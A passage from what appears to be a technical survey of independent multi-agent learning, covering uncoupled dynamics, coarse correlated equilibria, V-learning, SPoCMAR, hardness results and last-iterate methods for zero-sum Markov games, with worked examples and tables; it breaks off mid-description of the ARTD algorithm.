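Pure equilibria are harder to reach when players cannot see each other's actions. *Completely uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibria* (Babichenko, 2012) proves that no rule based only on a player's own actions and rewards leads play to a pure equilibrium with probability 1 in almost all games that have one. When actions are visible, the two-round rule does this in every game with a pure equilibrium. Germano and Lugosi's result does not contradict Babichenko's, because their players may settle on a mixed equilibrium and never stop making random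 test plays.

Hart and Mas-Colell had already suggested that players who see only their rewards would have to keep experimenting, even at an equilibrium, because they can find out whether another action would be better only by trying it. A player who sees the others' actions and knows its own payoff function can calculate this instead. Babichenko also showed that aiming for an approximate equilibrium avoids the problem, since a different rule based only on a player's own actions and rewards reaches an ε-equilibrium with probability 1.

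### Why these searches are slow

Germano and Lugosi estimate that the number of rounds needed grows as a power of 1/ε, with an exponent at least proportional to the total number of actions of all players, because a random search has to get every action probability approximately right at once. If probabilities are multiples of 1/100, a player with two actions has 101 possible mixed strategies, and a player with ten actions has about 4.3 trillion. Two players with ten actions each would have to search about 10²⁵ pairs.

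A cleverer rule is unlikely to solve this in general. If easily computed uncoupled rules always led quickly and accurately to equilibrium, simulating all the players on one computer would be an efficient algorithm for finding a Nash equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues explain that such an algorithm would contradict a standard assumption of complexity theory, even for two-player games.

### Average play and coarse correlated equilibrium

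A CCE is much easier to reach. Each player runs a bandit algorithm that keeps its own regret low, and once every player's regret per round is at most ε, their average joint play is an ε-approximate CCE. Standard algorithms such as EXP3 have a regret of about √(T · A log A) after T rounds with A actions, so the average regret falls to ε after about A log A/ε² rounds, ignoring constants. For ten actions and ε = 0.1, this is about 2,300 rounds, regardless of the number of players.

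As in Chicken, a CCE can pay more than the Nash equilibrium. In Jordan's game, a common draw can pick at random one of the six outcomes in which the players do not all show the same side. Each player then gets 2/3 on average. A player who commits to heads or tails beforehand gets only 1/2, the same as in the Nash equilibrium.

In other games, a CCE can give players lower payoffs than a Nash equilibrium, and low regret does not determine which CCE the players approach. Their current policies may also keep cycling, and playing the CCE after training requires shared randomness. In games with many states, keeping regret low may be infeasible, so this method can fail.

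### Where the coordination sits

In their 2003 paper, Hart and Mas-Colell point out the paradox that uncoupled players can reach correlated equilibrium but cannot be sure of reaching Nash equilibrium, even though Nash equilibrium requires no common draw. Correlated equilibrium is a stricter form of CCE in which a player cannot gain even by deviating after seeing its own part of the draw. Hart and Mas-Colell half-seriously propose a "Coordination Conservation Law", according to which some coordination must be in either the equilibrium concept or the learning dynamic.

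Low-regret learning suits independent learners because each player's regret bound holds whatever the others do. The players don't need to coordinate during training, but the resulting coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) relies on a random draw that they all share.

Regret testing is a harder case. Its target equilibrium has no common draw, so the coordination should be in the learning. Yet the players exchange no payoffs or actions, and the method meets the definition of strong independence because they can all use the same parameters. They do share a timetable, in which each player keeps its policy fixed for a whole day so that the other has time to measure its own rewards. Germano and Lugosi acknowledge that common parameters and synchronised blocks are a form of coordination. Foster and Young relax this somewhat by letting players use different numbers of past days and revise on different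 evenings.

The law therefore holds only if an agreement to keep play fixed counts as coordination. This agreement gives the players no information about the payoffs, so they have to search for a very long time. It is still a requirement that low-regret learning does not have.

### A rule for choosing the target

Nash equilibrium is a sensible target if the structure of the game makes up for the missing payoff information, or if the game is small enough to search. Zero-sum games have such a structure, and so do weakly acyclic games, in which, from any joint action, some sequence of single-player improvements leads to a pure equilibrium. Games in which all players receive the same reward are weakly acyclic. *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* cites rules that reach pure equilibria in weakly acyclic games using only each player's own rewards.

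| Game | Target | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, zero-sum | Nash equilibrium | low-regret learning for average policies, last-iterate methods for current ones |
| Weakly acyclic, including shared rewards | pure Nash equilibrium | reward-based rules designed for this class |
| Has a pure equilibrium, actions visible, at most a few hundred joint actions | pure Nash equilibrium | the two-round rule |
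| Other games with two or three actions per player and very few players | ε-Nash equilibrium | regret testing with a common timetable |
| All others | CCE | low-regret learning, with shared randomness for later play |

If the class of game is unknown, low-regret learning is the safest way to start. If the game turns out to be two-player and zero-sum, the players' average policies will already be close to a Nash equilibrium, and each player can play its own average policy without a shared random draw.

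## Choosing a reachable equilibrium in games with many states

In a one-state game, players approach a CCE if each runs a bandit algorithm with low regret. In a Markov game, actions also affect the next state, so a player who runs a separate bandit algorithm for every state can have low regret at each one and still have high regret over whole episodes.

### Why low regret at every state is not enough

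In a simple two-step game, both players first choose left or right. If their choices match, they enter a room and play one round of matching pennies. Otherwise the episode ends and player one earns 0. Player two goes left and shows heads in the room in odd-numbered episodes, and goes right and shows tails in even-numbered ones. Player one chooses each action with probability 1/2 at both steps.

Player one enters the room in half of the odd episodes and half of the even ones, so it meets heads and tails equally often there. Neither side of the coin would have earned it more than 0 on average, so it has no regret in the room. It also has no regret at the first step, because entering the room and staying out are both worth 0. But the policy "left, then heads" enters the room only in odd episodes, when player two shows heads, and earns 0.5 per episode. Player one's regret is therefore 0.5 per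 episode, although neither of its bandit algorithms has any.

The regret against a deviation μ is a weighted sum of what μ would have gained at each state:

Σₜ Σ_h Σ_s dₜ(s) · [Qₜ(s, μ) − Qₜ(s, πₜ)].

Here Qₜ(s, μ) is the player's expected reward from state s onwards if it follows μ for one step and then returns to its own policy of episode t. The weight dₜ(s) is the probability that the player would have reached s at step h in episode t by following μ. For a history-dependent deviation, the sum runs over histories instead of states. In the example, "left, then heads" puts a weight of 1 on the room in odd episodes and 0 in even ones, while player one's actual play reached it half the time in both. The player cannot correct for this difference, because the weights depend on the transition function and the other player's changing policy, and every deviation has its own weights.

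### V-learning

V-learning does not try to keep regret low during training. It extracts an equilibrium from the records afterwards. As Jin and colleagues define it for games with H steps and rewards between 0 and 1, each player keeps three things for every state s and step h: a visit counter, a bandit algorithm and an estimate V_h(s) of its future reward. The estimate starts at H + 1 − h, the most the player could still earn. On its t-th visit to s at step h, the player does the following:

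1. It draws an action from the bandit algorithm's current policy and observes its reward r and the next state s′.
2. It moves its estimate a fraction αₜ = (H + 1)/(H + t) of the way towards r + V_{h+1}(s′) + βₜ, where βₜ is a bonus that shrinks like 1/√t. Whenever it uses the estimate, it caps it at H + 1 − h.
3. It gives the bandit algorithm the loss (H − r − V_{h+1}(s′))/H for the action it took, and the algorithm updates the policy for s.

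The players explore because the high starting values and the bonus make the estimates optimistic. A rarely visited state still looks valuable, so the bandit algorithms at the previous step favour actions that seem to lead there.

The fraction αₜ gives recent visits more weight. After four visits to a state in a two-step game, the weights are 5%, 15%, 30% and 50%, from first visit to last. Early visits should count less because their updates used estimates of the next state's value that were still mostly optimistic assumption.

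After K episodes, the players can play the resulting CCE by replaying their past:

1. They draw one of the K episodes at random and call it k.
2. In the current state, they look up their visits to that state and step before episode k, draw one using the weights above, and set k to the episode of that visit.
3. Each player acts according to the policy its bandit algorithm had at that visit.
4. In the next state, they repeat steps 2 and 3 from the new k.

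Suppose the players draw episode 800. In the first state, they might then draw the visit from episode 640 and play the policies they used then. If the next state had come up 210 times before episode 640, they draw one of those 210 visits, perhaps from episode 555, and play the policies they used in that visit. They draw only from earlier visits because the update in episode 640 used the next state's estimate at that time, which was a weighted average over those visits. Apart from the bonus, the estimate for the first state therefore measures what the replayed policy earns.

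All players have to jump to the same visit. Each bandit algorithm has low regret against the policies that the others were using at the time, and separate draws would combine policies that were never played together. In Chicken, for example, suppose that "only the first driver stays" and "only the second driver stays" each make up half of the past episodes. With a common draw, each driver averages 4.5 and would get only 3.5 by always staying or 4 by always leaving. With separate draws, they crash a quarter of the time and average 3.75, so each would do better by always leaving.

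Players can coordinate their play of the CCE with a common random seed, sent to all of them once before they start. All players saw the same states, so their visit counters agree and the same random number selects the same visit for everyone. In two-player zero-sum games, the players can draw their random numbers separately.

### Why the number of joint actions does not matter

A bandit algorithm's regret bound depends on the player's own number of actions A and holds however the other players behave. At a state that the players have visited t times, the error of V-learning is about √(H³A/t), leaving out constants and logarithms. If K episodes are spread over S states, then t is about K/S. The errors of the H steps add up to

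H · √(H³SA/K) = √(H⁵SA/K).

Setting this equal to ε gives the H⁵SA/ε² episodes that V-learning needs. The number of players enters only through a logarithm. For ten players with five actions each, ten steps, ten states and ε = 0.5, the formula gives 20 million episodes. The corresponding formula for the centralised method, which contains the product of all the action counts, gives about 40 trillion. Mao and Başar developed a version of V-learning in parallel, with a bound H times larger.

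Jin and colleagues also obtain correlated equilibrium, which is stricter than CCE. This requires bandit algorithms with low swap regret, which compares a player's results with those the player would have got by following rules such as "whenever you played left, play right instead". The number of episodes rises to H⁵SA²/ε², or 100 million in the example.

### SPoCMAR and policies without memory

The replay makes V-learning's output awkward because a player's action in a state depends on which past episode the replay has reached, and therefore on earlier states and draws. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) developed SPoCMAR, an algorithm that outputs a Markov policy, in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*. Such a policy specifies one distribution over joint actions for each state and step, and the players make a fresh common draw from it every time.

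SPoCMAR works in stages, and each stage goes backwards from the last step of the game to the first:

1. To train at step h, the players follow policies from earlier stages up to that step, chosen because together they reach every state discovered so far.
2. At step h, each player uses a bandit algorithm for the state it is in. The values of later states are already fixed, because the players have finished training there.
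3. For each state, the players store the actions they took. Their new joint policy there is to draw one of those visits at random and repeat everyone's action from it.
4. After finishing step 1 of the game, they test how often the new policy reaches each state. If it reaches new states often enough, they start another stage. If not, they stop.

States that the players have not yet learned to reach count as if they paid the maximum reward, which encourages exploration here too.

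Because the earlier policies are joint draws, the players need common random bits both during and after training. SPoCMAR also needs far more data. Its bound is on the order of H¹⁰S³A/ε³ episodes, or 400 trillion in the example above, compared with 20 million for V-learning. A designer should therefore have a specific reason for wanting a Markov policy.

A stronger requirement is that the policy be stationary, meaning that it does the same thing in a state at every step. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang prove that finding a stationary CCE in discounted games is PPAD-hard, even with two players who take turns to act, a discount factor of 1/2, and a requirement only that the CCE be accurate to within a certain constant from every starting state. PPAD is a class of problems whose hardest members include finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player normal-form game, and researchers widely believe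 that no polynomial-time algorithm solves these hardest problems. In a turn-based game, only one player acts in each state, so there are no simultaneous actions to correlate, and finding a CCE is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium.

### What no efficient algorithm can produce

V-learning and SPoCMAR leave open whether players could do without shared bits, as they can in one-state games while they learn. They would need low regret during training itself. In 2023, Foster and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm achieves this in general, even if all players run it. Regret here includes regret against history-dependent policies. They have three results:

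| Players | Policies during training | What is impossible | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Markov | sublinear regret for every player in polynomial time | PPAD ≠ P |
| 3 | any that a computer can evaluate efficiently | the same | not all PPAD problems have efficient randomised algorithms |
| m + 1, unknown game | any | regret per episode below a constant divided by m, without exponentially many queries in m | none |

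Each query in the last row specifies a state and a joint action and returns every player's rewards and the exact transition probabilities, which is much more information than a private trajectory contains. In one-state games, by contrast, the regret of a standard bandit algorithm does not depend on the number of players.

All three proofs concern what Foster and colleagues call a sparse CCE. If every player has low regret over T episodes, drawing one of their T joint policies at random gives an approximate CCE. The players randomise independently within each policy, so this CCE is a mixture of only T independent policies. Foster and colleagues show that such a short mixture could be used to find a Nash equilibrium.

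In a single round of matching pennies, for example, an equal mixture of the four pairs of coins is a CCE, although none of the four pairs is a Nash equilibrium. Now suppose an episode has 100 rounds, the state shows the previous round's coins, and one of the four pairs is drawn and played for the whole episode. After the first round, player one knows which side player two is showing and can win the other 99, so the mixture is no longer a CCE.

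The proof for two players replaces matching pennies with an arbitrary normal-form game G, repeated for as many rounds as it has actions. A sparse CCE of the repeated game is a mixture of T policies. A player could use the early rounds to work out which policy was drawn, then play a best response for the rest of the episode. If each round halves the number of candidates, ten rounds are enough for about 1,000 policies. The player cannot always identify the policy exactly, but it can still predict the opponent's next action by weighting each candidate according to how well it has predicted so far. Because the mixture is a CCE, responding to these predictions cannot raise the player's expected payoff. The players must therefore already be close to a Nash equilibrium of G under some policy in the mixture, at some round and state. Checking every policy, round and state finds this equilibrium, so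 a polynomial-time algorithm for sparse CCE would also find Nash equilibria in polynomial time.

If policies can depend on the history, the other players might deter such a deviation by punishing it later in the episode. Foster and colleagues therefore add a third player, the kibitzer, who recommends an action to one of the other two. The kibitzer's reward is whatever that player would have gained by following the advice, and the same amount is subtracted from the player's reward. The others can't punish the kibitzer, because it can always guarantee itself a reward of at least 0. It can therefore safely work out which policy was drawn and give good advice, unless the other two are already near a Nash equilibrium. It is still unknown whether two players with history-dependent policies face the same obstacle.

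The problem is hard because the required output is a short list of policies in which the players randomise independently, not because records are private. The computational results hold even for a central algorithm that knows the whole game and controls every player, and the timetable loophole, which lets players rebuild the joint record, would not help. V-learning runs in polynomial time from private records because its output is not such a list. Foster and colleagues calculate that writing that output as a mixture of independent policies can take K^(KHS+1) policies. With K = 1,000 episodes, H = 10 steps and S = 10 states, that is about 10^300,003.

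If PPAD ≠ P, it also follows that players running V-learning cannot all have low regret while they train. With shared bits, they can limit their total regret by training for T^(2/3) of T episodes and playing the resulting CCE for the rest. For T = one million, they train for 10,000 episodes. The error of the CCE is then about 1/√10,000 = 0.01 per episode, ignoring the other factors, so the remaining 990,000 episodes also add about 10,000 to the regret.

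The computational theorems describe how the required computation grows in the worst case, and they have few implications for small games. The theorem for two players requires T < exp(ε²√n/32), where √n is the number of actions in G. With 1,000 actions and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 1.4, so the theorem does not cover any mixture of two or more policies. For a game with a few states, a designer can often compute a Nash equilibrium directly.

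### Counting only Markov deviations

The proof relies on a deviating player that remembers earlier rounds. *Regret Minimization and Convergence to Equilibria in General-sum Markov Games* (Erez, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2022) counts only deviations to Markov policies, which ignore earlier rounds. Its analysis starts from the weights dₜ(s). In the example with the room, player one's learners failed because player two switched abruptly between two policies. If all players change their policies slowly, the weights also change slowly, and a suitable learner at each state can adapt to these changes without knowing the weights.

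Each player therefore uses optimistic mirror descent, a gradient method that treats the latest values as a forecast of the next ones. When everyone uses it, the policies move little in total. Erez and colleagues obtain a swap regret of about T^(3/4) if players receive exact values for their actions. With private trajectories, the regret is about T^(8/9), provided the game reaches every state often enough. The average regret then falls like T^(−1/9), so halving it takes 512 times as many episodes.

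It is unclear how general this result is. Yorulmaz and colleagues cite a 2025 version of the paper and say its guarantee covers only games in which players affect each other's losses but not each other's transitions. The 2022 version treats that case separately and gives it a much smaller regret, of order log T with exact values. Yorulmaz and colleagues also list as an open question whether a polynomial-time, radically uncoupled algorithm exists for general Markov games with Markov policies. It is worth checking the T^(8/9) bound against the later version before relying on it.

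Even where the guarantee holds, it may be too weak. In the two-round game of matching pennies described earlier, a player can have no regret against Markov policies and still win less than it could by remembering its first reward. Restricting the comparison to Markov policies is reasonable if the players' policies have no memory, but hard to defend if an opponent could use a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next.

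### Slow learning without shared bits

In September 2026, Yorulmaz and colleagues published a radically uncoupled algorithm with low regret against all deviations, including history-dependent ones. The algorithm is slow, which is how it avoids the hardness results. Each player has a learner for each state, and learners at early steps of the game change their policies much more slowly than those at later steps.

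Each learner keeps a base policy. Before an episode, it computes an adjusted policy from the base policy, using the previous episode's values as a forecast of the new ones, and plays the adjusted policy. After the episode, it updates the base policy with the new values. If the values have hardly changed, the forecast was nearly right and using it does little harm.

The step size at step h of the game is

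η_h = η₀ · T^(−α_h), with α_h = (3(H − h) + 1)/(3H + 1).

For H = 2 and η₀ = 1, this gives η₁ = T^(−4/7) and η₂ = T^(−1/7). With ten million episodes, the step sizes are 0.0001 and 0.1, so the second learner moves 1,000 times as fast as the first.

Leaving constants aside, three costs determine the regret:

- Small steps make a learner slow to leave its starting policy. This costs 1/η_h, which is largest at the first step: 1/η₁ = T^(4/7).
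- The weights at step 2 drift, but only as fast as the policies at step 1 change. This costs T · η₁/η₂ = T^(1 − 4/7 + 1/7) = T^(4/7).
- Forecasts are wrong when later policies change. This costs up to T · η₂³ = T^(4/7).

The chosen step sizes make the three equal. Dividing by T gives an average regret of T^(−3/7), and the same calculation for H steps gives T^(−3/(3H+1)).

With ten steps, each learner has to be slower than the one after it, which leaves less room between their step sizes. Over T = 10 million episodes, neighbouring step sizes differ by a factor of only T^(3/31), or about 4.8, and the average regret falls by only the same factor.

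| | H = 2 | H = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate with exact values | t^(−3/7) | t^(−3/31) |
| Factor in episodes for half the regret, exact values | 5 | 1,290 |
| Factor for a tenth of the regret, exact values | 215 | 22 billion |
| Factor for half the regret, private trajectories | 40 | 10,300 |
| Episodes that guarantee a regret of 0.1, exact values, two players with two actions each | over 100 million | about 10^57 |

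When trajectories are private, the players estimate their values over blocks of episodes in which policies are frozen. The blocks have to grow like 1/ε³, so the factors in the fourth row are larger. The last row uses the theorem's constants and a favourable choice of η₀.

These constants are probably very pessimistic. Yorulmaz and colleagues tested the algorithm on four small games, with 1,000 episodes of exact feedback and 500,000 episodes of private trajectories. The players' largest average gain from deviating fell in all four games. But every state in those games comes up in at least 5% of episodes whatever the players do, so the tests don't cover states that are hard to reach.

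### Discounted games

Discounting limits how many steps matter. If rewards shrink by a factor γ per step, the players can ignore everything after step L once γ^L/(1 − γ) is at most ε/2. For ε = 0.1, the smallest such L is 6 when γ = 0.5 and 51 when γ = 0.9. Running the layered algorithm on the shortened game gives the required accuracy for the full game.

For a fixed γ, L grows like log(1/ε), so the number of episodes is roughly 1/ε raised to a power proportional to log(1/ε). This growth is called quasi-polynomial because it is faster than any fixed power of 1/ε but much slower than an exponential. Even so, with γ = 0.9 and L = 51, the rate is T^(−3/154), and halving the regret in the shortened game takes nearly three quadrillion times as many episodes.

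Yorulmaz and colleagues also show that a polynomial-time algorithm is unlikely. If the standard PPAD problem takes exponential time (the "exponential time hypothesis for PPAD"), then for any fixed discount factor, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a sufficiently accurate CCE made up of polynomially many independent Markov policies. The error allowed shrinks polynomially as the game grows.

The proof adapts the repeated game of Foster and colleagues. It repeats a normal-form game with n actions only about log n times, so discounting shrinks the last rewards by at most a power of n. A sufficiently accurate CCE still yields a Nash equilibrium, which takes quasi-polynomial time to find under the assumption. This bound also applies to centralized algorithms. Both the bound and the algorithm's complexity are quasi-polynomial, but their exact exponents still differ.

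### Choosing what to give up

A designer who wants independent learners in a general Markov game must accept a tradeoff. The table compares what is required to halve the error when players learn from private trajectories.

| Concession | Method | What the players reach | Factor in episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| shared bits after training | V-learning | CCE | 4 |
| shared bits during and after training | SPoCMAR | Markov CCE | 8 |
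| only Markov deviations count | Erez and colleagues, 2022 version | correlated equilibrium against Markov deviations | 512 |
| slow convergence | Yorulmaz and colleagues | low regret against all deviations | 40 for H = 2, 10,300 for H = 10 |

Shared random bits are the easiest concession to make if one owner controls all the players. The owner can install a common seed beforehand, and the seed carries no information about the payoffs. But a CCE only rules out gains from deviations that a player commits to before knowing the draw. If the seed selects an episode of matching pennies in which player two showed heads and lost, player two can find this in its own records and show tails instead. Competing owners therefore have a reason to deviate from the replay, and they would also have to agree on a seed.

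Restricting the game can help more than any change of algorithm if the restriction removes the source of the difficulty. When players cannot affect each other's transitions, the weights dₜ(s) do not depend on the other players' policies, and with exact values the average regret falls nearly as fast as 1/T. Other restrictions help less. *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* (2026) studies games in which a player's reward depends only on its own action and a summary of everyone else's, such as total traffic on a road. Its version of V-learning has a bound of the same order as V-learning's bound for general games.

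In single-controller games, only one player's actions affect how the state changes. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) notes that fictitious play reaches a stationary Nash equilibrium in such games if they are two-player zero-sum or give all players the same reward. But players in fictitious play respond to the frequencies of the others' past actions, which independent learners do not see.

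If the agents have different owners and the game has no helpful structure, accepting slow convergence is the only concession in the table that requires neither a common seed nor a limit on what opponents can remember. This is realistic for games of two or three steps. For longer games, the designer should shorten the horizon or look for structure before training.

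## Training independent learners in two-player zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game with one state, low-regret learning brings the players' average policies close to a Nash equilibrium. Getting the policies they actually play to converge is harder, and the most obvious method fails even in matching pennies.

### Gradient play that circles

Suppose both players know their exact gradients, use a step size of 0.125, and start at p = 0.6 and q = 0.5. At each step, player one adds 0.125 × 2(2q − 1) to p, and player two subtracts 0.125 × 2(2p − 1) from q.

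| Steps taken | p | q | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

Player one starts by playing heads too often, so player two shifts towards tails. Heads then loses money for player one, so player one also shifts towards tails, and player two goes back to heads. Every step multiplies the pair's distance from equilibrium by about 1.12. With steps a tenth as large, the factor is about 1.001, so the pair still moves away from equilibrium, only more slowly. Once the probabilities reach the limits of 0 and 1, the players keep circling along the edges.

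The average of the first eight policy pairs has a gap of only 0.22. Averaging helps here because expected reward in a one-state game is linear in each player's policy. In a Markov game, a new policy changes both the rewards and the time spent in each state, so the value is not linear in each player's policy. Daskalakis and colleagues warn that averaging may fail in this case.

Players can cycle even when they make larger updates using exact values for their actions. Anne Condon showed this in 1990 for turn-based games that pay rewards only in final states. As Daskalakis and colleagues report, the players may cycle if both use policy iteration, which repeatedly switches to the actions that currently look best, or if both compute a full best response in every episode. But they converge if one uses policy iteration while the other computes a best response each time.

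### One slow player and one fast player

Daskalakis and colleagues obtain a similar asymmetry from ordinary policy gradients by giving the players very different step sizes. To reach a target error of ε, the players repeat the following steps:

1. The slow player mixes a share of about ε of uniformly random play into its policy, and the fast player mixes in about ε².
2. They play one episode, and each computes its REINFORCE estimate from its private trajectory.
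3. The slow player moves its parameters x by η_x times its estimate, with η_x of order ε^10.5. The fast player moves y by η_y times its own, with η_y of order ε^6.
4. Each player replaces the result with the nearest valid set of probabilities and discards the episode.

Ignoring constants, the fast player's steps are about 30,000 times as large as the slow player's when ε = 0.1. Halving ε shrinks the fast steps by a factor of 64 and the slow ones by a factor of about 1,400.

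Matching pennies with exact gradients shows the effect of unequal step sizes. Suppose player one uses steps of 0.00125 and player two uses steps of 0.125. From p = 0.6, player two reaches "always tails" after about 11 steps, while player one has barely moved. Player one then drifts down towards 0.5 because it is losing to a best-responding opponent. When p falls below 0.5, player two switches to heads, which pushes p back up. In the long run, q swings between 0 and 1, but p stays between about 0.45 and 0.55, so player one can lose at most about 0.1 a round on average. A larger ratio between the step sizes narrows the range of p.

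The fast player has generally almost finished adapting before the slow player's policy changes noticeably. The slow player's gradient is therefore close to the gradient of its worst-case value, and following it raises the value the slow player can guarantee against any opponent.

This works only if gradients do not vanish at bad policies. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that, while the opponent's policy stays fixed, a player whose gradient offers no improvement is playing close to a best response, apart from an error due to exploration. How close depends on the minimax mismatch coefficient, which measures how poorly the starting states cover the states visited when one player best-responds to the other. For each opponent policy and a best response to it, the share of time the players spend in each state is divided by the probability of starting there, and the largest ratio is kept. If several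 best responses exist, the one with the smallest such ratio is used. The coefficient is the largest resulting value across all opponent policies and both players.

If a best responder spends half its time in a state where 1% of episodes start, the ratio is 50. If no episodes start in that state, the ratio is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. A designer who controls the simulator can keep the ratio finite by starting each episode in a state chosen uniformly at random. With 20 states, the ratio for each state is then at most 20.

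The number of episodes required grows polynomially with 1/ε, the mismatch coefficient, the numbers of states and actions, and 1/ζ, where ζ is the smallest probability that the game ends at any step. But the guarantee has three limits:

- It covers only the slow player. In the matching-pennies example, the fast player's policy is often as exploitable as a policy can be.
- It holds on average over all the slow player's policies. If a designer picks one of them at random, its expected error is at most ε, but the last one may be worse.
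- The players must agree in advance who is slow, so the method is not strongly independent.

To get a good policy for each side, the designer can train twice with the roles swapped, which doubles the cost.

### The ratio game

Daskalakis and colleagues also looked for a method with equal step sizes. In the extragradient method, both players take a trial step, compute their gradients at the trial policies, then return to their original policies and take the real step using those gradients. In matching pennies with a step size of 0.125, this reduces the distance from equilibrium by about 10% per step, whereas plain gradient play increases it by 12%.

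One test of the method used von Neumann's ratio game, which has one state. Each pair of actions determines a reward and a probability that the game stops. If the average reward per round is r̄ and the average stopping probability is s̄, the value satisfies V = r̄ + (1 − s̄)V, so V = r̄/s̄. Dividing by s̄ makes the value nonlinear in each player's strategy, even with a single state.

In one game from the family they analyse, each player chooses A or B. If player one chooses A, the game stops with probability 0.1 after each round, and player one earns 1 per round against A and −0.5 against B. If player one chooses B, the game stops at once, and player one earns 0.5 against A and nothing against B. In the only equilibrium, both choose B. If both instead choose A 90% of the time, player one's gradient towards A is about 22 and player two's gradient towards B is about 7, so a joint gradient step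 moves the pair further from equilibrium.

This matters because the usual proof that extragradient converges requires that the combined gradient never point away from the equilibrium. Daskalakis and colleagues ran the method with exact gradients on two ratio games, from starting points where this condition fails, and it converged in both. In one game, where the condition fails even close to the equilibrium, the method converged more slowly and oscillated. Experiments on randomly generated games with several states also suggested convergence. They therefore asked whether extragradient with a constant step size converges in every ratio game whose stopping probability stays above some positive number.

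A positive answer would not be enough for independent learners, because they have to estimate their gradients. Both players would have to play their trial policies at the same time, for long enough to measure them, so they would need synchronised phases.

### A one-state game at every state

Methods with symmetric roles mostly build on Shapley's minimax value iteration. It starts with an estimate of each state's value and treats each state as a one-state "local game". The payoff for a pair of actions in this game is the immediate reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. The local game's equilibrium value becomes the state's new estimate. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so 22 rounds are enough to reduce it to a tenth when γ = 0.9.

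Value iteration requires the rewards and the transition function. Independent learners have to use samples instead, while changes in the value estimates change the local games.

In Sayin, Zhang and Leslie's decentralised Q-learning (2021), each player estimates what its own actions earn and plays a smoothed best response, which favours the actions that look best without playing any of them with certainty. The convergence result doesn't include a rate, and Cai and colleagues note that it covers only value estimates, so the players' policies may still cycle.

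Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, gave a method of this type with a bound on the number of samples. A player keeps a policy π(s) and an estimate q(s, a) for each of its own actions. With the value estimates v held fixed, it repeats three steps:

1. It moves its policy in every state a small fraction β towards a softmax of its estimates, which gives action a a probability proportional to exp(q(s, a)/τ).
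2. It plays an action and observes its reward r and the next state s′.
3. It moves q(s, a) for that action a fraction α of the way towards r + γv(s′).

The fraction β is much smaller than α, so the estimates can keep up with the opponent's changing policy. After a fixed number of rounds, the player sets v(s) to the average of its estimates under its own policy and starts again. Because each player keeps its own v, the two values for a state may not sum to zero, so the local games are only approximately zero-sum during learning. The proof must also bound this mismatch.

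The temperature τ controls how random the softmax is. If one action has a reward of 1 and the other has a reward of 0, a player with τ = 0.5 chooses the worse one 12% of the time. Such errors make up the smoothing bias, which can increase the duality gap by as much as 2τ log m in a one-state game with m actions per player. For two actions and τ = 0.1, that is about 0.14.

The 2023 bound of about 1/ε² samples is for getting within ε of a gap that still includes the smoothing bias, so it does not imply a t^(−1/2) rate of convergence to a true equilibrium. Reaching a true equilibrium also requires shrinking τ, which makes the softmax almost stop exploring. With two actions and rewards between −1 and 1, the analysis guarantees only that each action has probability at least 1/(1 + e^(2/τ)), or about two in a billion for τ = 0.1. The bound on the samples needed for a true equilibrium therefore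 grows exponentially with 1/ε.

*Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) solves this by mixing a share τ of uniformly random play into the softmax. With two actions and τ = 0.1, each action has a probability of at least 5%. The bound on the number of samples needed to reach a true ε-Nash equilibrium becomes about 1/ε⁸, which corresponds to a rate of t^(−1/8).

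### Optimistic gradients and entropy

*Last-iterate Convergence of Decentralized Optimistic Gradient Descent/Ascent* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2021) uses optimistic gradients instead of best responses. In each state, a player keeps a base policy and plays an adjusted version of it, as in the algorithm of Yorulmaz and colleagues. The player uses its latest gradient to forecast the next one, so it needs no separate trial phase.

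Wei and colleagues add a critic, an estimate of each state's value that moves by a smaller fraction at each update. The players use it to define the local games because, if they used the exact value of their current policies, a change of policy in one state would immediately change the games in the states that lead to it. To estimate their gradients, the players freeze their policies for a block of rounds. For an error of ε, each block needs about 1/ε³ rounds, multiplied by a bound on how long the players take to get from one state to another. The players must know this bound and start each block at the same time.

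The resulting rate for the duality gap is t^(−1/8), but the constants are very large. With γ = 0.9 and ten states, the theorem requires a step size of at most one ten-millionth. The bound on the number of rounds also grows as 1/C¹⁰, where C measures how steeply the gap rises as policies move away from equilibrium, so halving C makes the bound about 1,000 times as large.

Wei and colleagues also prove that their method is rational, meaning that a player learns a best response if its opponent settles on a fixed policy. They give the example of a market whose operator can recommend a learning rule to traders but cannot enforce it. If all the traders adopt a rule that is both rational and convergent, they reach an equilibrium. A trader who adopts it still learns a best response if the others play fixed policies.

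The Markov-game algorithm of Cai and colleagues works without blocks and without knowing travel times. A player updates its policy in a state after every visit, with step sizes that depend only on the number of visits, and uses entropy to keep the policy from becoming nearly deterministic too early. The gap shrinks at a rate of t^(−1/(9+ν)), where ν can be any positive number, but the bound also contains the factor L^(2+1/ν), where L is the longest expected travel time between two states. Lowering ν from 1 to 0.1 improves the rate slightly, from t^(−1/10) to t^(−1/9.1), but raises the factor from L³ to L¹².

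### Adaptive Regularized TD Learning

The algorithm of Cai and colleagues uses one number per state both to average noisy samples and to define the local games. The average should update quickly, but the players need local games that change slowly. Zhang's *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) separates the two tasks with an algorithm called Adaptive Regularized TD Learning (ARTD). Each player keeps two numbers per state, a slow value w(s) that defines the local games and a fast average z(s) of the samples. Both start at 1/2 and estimate player one's value on a scale from 0 to 1.

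The player divides its rounds into covers. A cover ends once the players have acted at least once in every state. During a cover, w and the temperature τ stay fixed. In each round, the player does the following:

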